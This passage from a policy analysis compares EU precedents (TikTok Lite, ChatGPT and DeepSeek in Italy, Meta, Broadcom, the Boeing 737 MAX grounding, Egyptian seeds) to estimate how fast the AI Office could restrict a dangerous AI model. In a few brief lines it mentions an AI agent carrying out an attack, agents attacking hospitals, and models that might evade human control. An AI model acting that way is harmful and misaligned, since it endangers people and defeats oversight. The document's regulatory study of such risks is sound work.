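Acting against the service also leaves the model on sale, so anyone blocked from the chatbot could find the same model in another company's product. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the split between the AI Office and national authorities to hinder timely intervention against AI agents. For example, if 50 companies, including the provider, had built agents on a dangerous model, the Office could remove the provider's agent, but national authorities would have to deal with the other 49.

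The advantage of an order about the chatbot comes after the decision, if the company refuses to comply. The company would face daily payments, and the Office could ask internet companies to block access to the service. Ignoring a request about the model would lead to a single fine, at least five weeks later. If the Commission expected a provider to resist, and could show that the chatbot had broken a rule, it should use both powers on the same day.

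## How fast regulators have acted in comparable cases

Regulators have taken products off the European market in as little as two days, but the Commission took 187 and 357 days to issue its two most recent interim orders in competition law. None of the cases below involved the AI Act, so they are only a partial guide to how long an order against a model would take.

The last column shows the number of days from the first formal step to the order or suspension, or from the trigger if the order was itself the first step.

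| Case | Trigger | First formal step | Deadline set | Outcome | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2019) | Second fatal crash, 10 March | Grounding order, 12 March | Same evening | Aircraft grounded | 2 |
| DeepSeek in Italy (2025) | Sudden popularity in January | Information request, 28 January | 20 days to answer | Order on 30 January, after the app had left Italian stores | 2 |
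| TikTok Lite rewards (2024) | Launch without a risk assessment | Information request, 17 April | 24 hours to send the assessment | Voluntary suspension, 24 April | 7 |
| ChatGPT in Italy (2023) | Data leak, 20 March | Order, 30 March | Immediate effect | Access blocked the next day | 10 |
| Egyptian seeds (2011) | *E. coli* outbreak reported in late May | Withdrawal and import ban, 6 July | Ban until 31 October | Seeds withdrawn | About 45 |
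| Meta and WhatsApp (2025–26) | Ban on rival AI assistants, 15 October | Proceedings opened, 4 December | 5 working days to comply | Order, 9 June | 187 |
| Broadcom (2018–19) | Reports of exclusive contracts | Information requests, 24 October | 30 days to comply | Order, 16 October | 357 |

### TikTok Lite: a suspension without an order

Christoph considers the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its powers. In one case under that act, the Commission got a product feature switched off within a week, without issuing an order.

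In April 2024, TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos or inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children, and suspected that TikTok had no effective way of checking users' ages.

Very large platforms must submit a risk assessment before they launch a feature like this. *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that on 17 April the Commission asked TikTok to submit its assessment within 24 hours. TikTok missed the deadline.

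Five days after the request, the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme throughout the EU. It gave TikTok one more day to send the assessment and two days to argue against the suspension (*European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok*, 2024). TikTok sent the assessment on 23 April. It suspended the programme for new users on 24 April and for existing users by the end of the week (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok suspends rewards in Lite app in the wake of EU probe*).

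TikTok initially promised to suspend its Lite Rewards programme for new users for only 60 days. It later offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made this binding on 5 August 2024, 105 days after opening proceedings. *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (European Commission, 2024) describes this as the first case the Commission closed under the Digital Services Act. The 105 days mattered less because TikTok had already suspended the programme.

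The Commission's 24-hour deadline for TikTok was reasonable because TikTok should already have had the document the Commission requested. In an emergency, the AI Office could set the same deadline for an AI company to hand over its existing test results, and save questions that require new work for later.

The TikTok case is less useful for estimating how long an order would take. TikTok gave in on the day of its deadline to object, so the Commission never had to adopt the suspension. TikTok also had little to lose, since the programme was new and available in only two countries. A company told to withdraw its main AI model would have much more reason to resist. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases.

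### Broadcom and Meta: interim orders that took months

The Commission has ordered interim measures only twice under current competition law, according to Slaughter and May.

Broadcom, an American chipmaker, had agreements with six manufacturers of TV set-top boxes and modems. The Commission suspected that these agreements shut out competitors by making the manufacturers buy all or nearly all of certain chips from Broadcom. The Commission sent its first information requests on 24 October 2018 and ordered Broadcom to stop applying the relevant terms on 16 October 2019.

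The dispute with Meta began on 15 October 2025, when the company banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from the software interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The Commission opened proceedings on 4 December. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said the same day that she was considering interim measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Risks Temporary Ban on WhatsApp AI Plan Amid EU Probe* (2025), but the order still took more than six months.

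The dates in the Broadcom and Meta cases show how long each stage took. The Broadcom dates come from the European Commission's decision in *Case AT.40608* (2019), and the Meta dates come from Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* and PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). The "objections" are the Commission's written case for interim measures.

| Stage | Broadcom | Meta |
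| --- | --- | --- |
| First formal step to objections | 245 days | 67 days |
| Objections to the company's reply | 27 days | 21 days |
| Reply to oral hearing | 28 days | 64 days |
| Oral hearing to order | 57 days | 35 days |
| **Total** | **357 days** | **187 days** |

The Commission prepared its objections to Meta much faster than those to Broadcom, although it may have gathered information on Meta before it opened proceedings. Once its objections were ready, it still needed about four months in each case to hear the company and finish the decision (112 days for Broadcom and 120 for Meta).

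Meta prolonged its case by changing its policy. On 4 March 2026, two days after the Commission received Meta's reply, Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission then had to examine the fee, and it sent new objections on 15 April. Ribera thought the fee was too high for competitors to stay in business, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). An AI company could cause a similar delay by releasing a new safety filter just as the Commission was about to restrict its model.

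The final order gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). An earlier order had given Broadcom 30 days. The order against Meta lasts until June 2029 unless the investigation ends sooner.

Meta has challenged the order in court (Ferrari and Hirst, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, 17 August 2026). The Commission has since published the full decision, which rejects Meta's argument that rivals didn't need WhatsApp to reach users, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. No judgment was publicly known by early December 2026, and the Commission has no deadline for finishing its investigation.

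An order against a dangerous model would probably take less time than these cases did. In a case about abuse of market power, the Commission has to define the market, show that the company dominates it, and explain how the company's conduct harms competition. The Broadcom decision runs to more than 120 pages, nearly 60 of them on whether the company had abused its position. The Commission wouldn't have to do this economic analysis or hold an oral hearing to withdraw a model that gives instructions for making a nerve agent.

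National authorities can be quicker, even in competition law. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how Italy's competition authority also ordered interim measures over the WhatsApp policy. The authority started considering them in late November 2025 and ordered them about four weeks later. But it had been investigating Meta's AI assistant since July, so it already knew much of the case.

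### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against two AI chatbots within days. EU data protection law lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data, and a chatbot can hardly operate without using its users' data.

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked information about some users' conversations and payments. The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation at the same time, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The order is dated 30 March. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Access ended on 31 March, 11 days after the leak.

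The Garante's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases, and the authority's other members ratified it on 8 April. The Commission would struggle to let one commissioner act alone in this way, because its rules normally require all the commissioners to make politically important decisions together.

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and they held a video call two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to have the limit lifted. These included publishing a privacy notice, letting people object to the use of their data, and asking users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI blocked it.

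This case is a good template for a temporary restriction. The authority stopped the service first, heard the company within a week, and within 12 days of the order set out what the company had to do to bring the service back. But OpenAI could meet most of the conditions by adding notices and forms to its website. A company would probably need longer to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, and testing the fix would take more time.

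The order also left OpenAI's models available in other products. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used one of them, stayed online in Italy.

The Garante would also find it harder to repeat the order today. In 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, so the Irish authority would normally lead a case. Other authorities can still act alone in urgent cases, but their measures can last no more than three months.

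The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. On 28 January it gave DeepSeek 20 days to say what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, two days after its request, the Garante found this answer inadequate and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

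It is less clear when access ended, or whether it ended at all. People who had already installed the app could reportedly keep using it, and the website stayed reachable. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case about DeepSeek's failure to warn users that its answers could be false, which suggests that people in Italy were still using the service. Anyone could also download the weights of DeepSeek's main model, and the order did not affect those copies.

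The two Italian cases took a similar time but had very different results. OpenAI, which received an order after ten days, wanted to keep doing business in Europe and cooperated within days. DeepSeek received an order after two days but denied that the authority had any power over it, and the order achieved less than the one against OpenAI.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. On the evening of 12 March, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all flights of the aircraft in Europe through an emergency airworthiness directive, which operators must follow immediately. EASA issues these directives when it finds an unsafe condition that could affect other aircraft of the same type, and it doesn't have to consult the manufacturer or airlines first.

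EASA grounded the 737 MAX without knowing what had caused the crash, because another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and the agency said it couldn't rule out that the two accidents had similar causes. On the day EASA grounded the aircraft, the US aviation regulator said it saw no basis for doing so, but it reversed its position on 13 March.

Several European countries, including Britain, France and Germany, had closed their airspace to the aircraft earlier on Tuesday. This put pressure on EASA to act and meant it wasn't deciding alone. The Commission would be more on its own with an AI model, because national authorities can't ban one themselves.

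An aircraft needs approval to carry passengers, so the manufacturer has to show that it is safe, both before it enters service and before it returns to service after a grounding. EASA let the 737 MAX fly again only in January 2021, more than 22 months after grounding it. AI companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. If the Commission withdrew a model, it would have to justify the measure in court, and a long withdrawal would become harder to defend if the evidence didn't improve.

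The two-day figure is also a misleading estimate of how quickly regulators respond to a new danger. EASA grounded the aircraft 134 days after the Indonesian crash. In between, regulators told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying. A first serious incident involving an AI model might lead to a similar partial measure, such as a new filter, with a withdrawal only after a second incident.

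### Withdrawing Egyptian seeds

EU food law gives the Commission an emergency power to suspend the sale or import of food that is likely to pose a serious risk if member states can't contain the risk. In the most urgent cases, the Commission can act provisionally and have the measure confirmed within 10 working days.

In late May 2011, Germany reported an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* that eventually killed about 50 people. Investigators traced it to sprouts in June and then, after a smaller outbreak in France, to fenugreek seeds from Egypt. The European Food Safety Authority published this finding on 5 July. The next day, the Commission adopted a decision requiring member states to withdraw and destroy seeds from the exporter concerned. It also banned imports of several kinds of Egyptian seeds and beans until 31 October.

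The order took a day, but finding out what to ban took about six weeks. An AI case could be delayed in the same way if, for example, investigators knew that an AI agent had attacked hospitals but not which company's model it used. In July 2026, Hugging Face at first knew that an AI agent had carried out an attack but not which company's model it used.

The authorities in Hamburg also made a costly mistake on 26 May, when they named Spanish cucumbers as a source of the infections. Further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain, and the EU dropped its warning on 1 June. By then people had stopped buying vegetables, and the EU later set aside more than €200 million to compensate growers. If the Commission withdrew the wrong AI model, it would harm an innocent company and leave the dangerous model on the market.

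The comparison with seeds is imperfect because the Commission regularly takes food safety measures, with help from an established agency and a committee of national officials, while the first withdrawal of an AI model would be less routine. Seeds are also easier to collect than downloaded model weights, though some of these seeds had been imported as early as 2009, and people must already have eaten many of them.

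### Why some cases take days and others months

An express emergency power helps most if the regulator can use it before hearing the company. EASA, the Garante and the Commission under food law could all do this. In competition law, the Commission has an express power to order interim measures, but it must hear the company first, which is partly why Broadcom and Meta had months to argue.

The AI Act's rules on hearings are closer to those in the faster cases, because the Commission can postpone the hearing in an emergency. But the Commission's lawyers would probably want more time for a first case than EASA needed for a routine type of order.

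How fast a regulator can act also depends on what it has to prove. In the TikTok case, the only question was whether the company had submitted a risk assessment. EASA needed only a reasonable suspicion that two crashes were connected. The Commission spent much longer on Broadcom because it had to predict how contracts would affect competition over several years. Establishing whether an AI model gives working instructions for an attack is fairly simple, but establishing whether it might one day evade human control requires a prediction, much as in the Broadcom case.

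A company's response can greatly shorten or lengthen a case. TikTok and OpenAI stopped quickly, while Meta replied in detail, changed its policy, attended an oral hearing and then went to court. The difference probably had more to do with what the companies stood to lose than with their characters. TikTok gave up one feature, and OpenAI lost access to one country for four weeks. Meta was defending its control over who could offer AI assistants on one of the world's largest messaging services. Withdrawing a leading AI model from all 27 EU countries would cost its provider far more than TikTok or OpenAI lost, so the Commission should expect a response more like Meta's, unless the evidence of danger is so strong that contesting it would embarrass the company.

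EASA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without Boeing's cooperation because airlines could carry out the order. Boeing said on 12 March that it had full confidence in the aircraft, but airlines still had to stop flying it. By contrast, the Commission can address measures under Article 93 of the AI Act only to the model's provider.

Finally, a regulator can act more easily if customers have something else to use. European airlines could fly or lease other aircraft, though the grounding still disrupted their schedules. TikTok Lite's users still had the rest of the app, and most people don't need fenugreek sprouts. For many uses of AI, such as drafting emails, a competitor's model would do. But a hospital that had spent a year adapting its software to one model might need weeks to switch safely. The easiest substitute would often be the same provider's previous model, if it didn't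 have the same fault.
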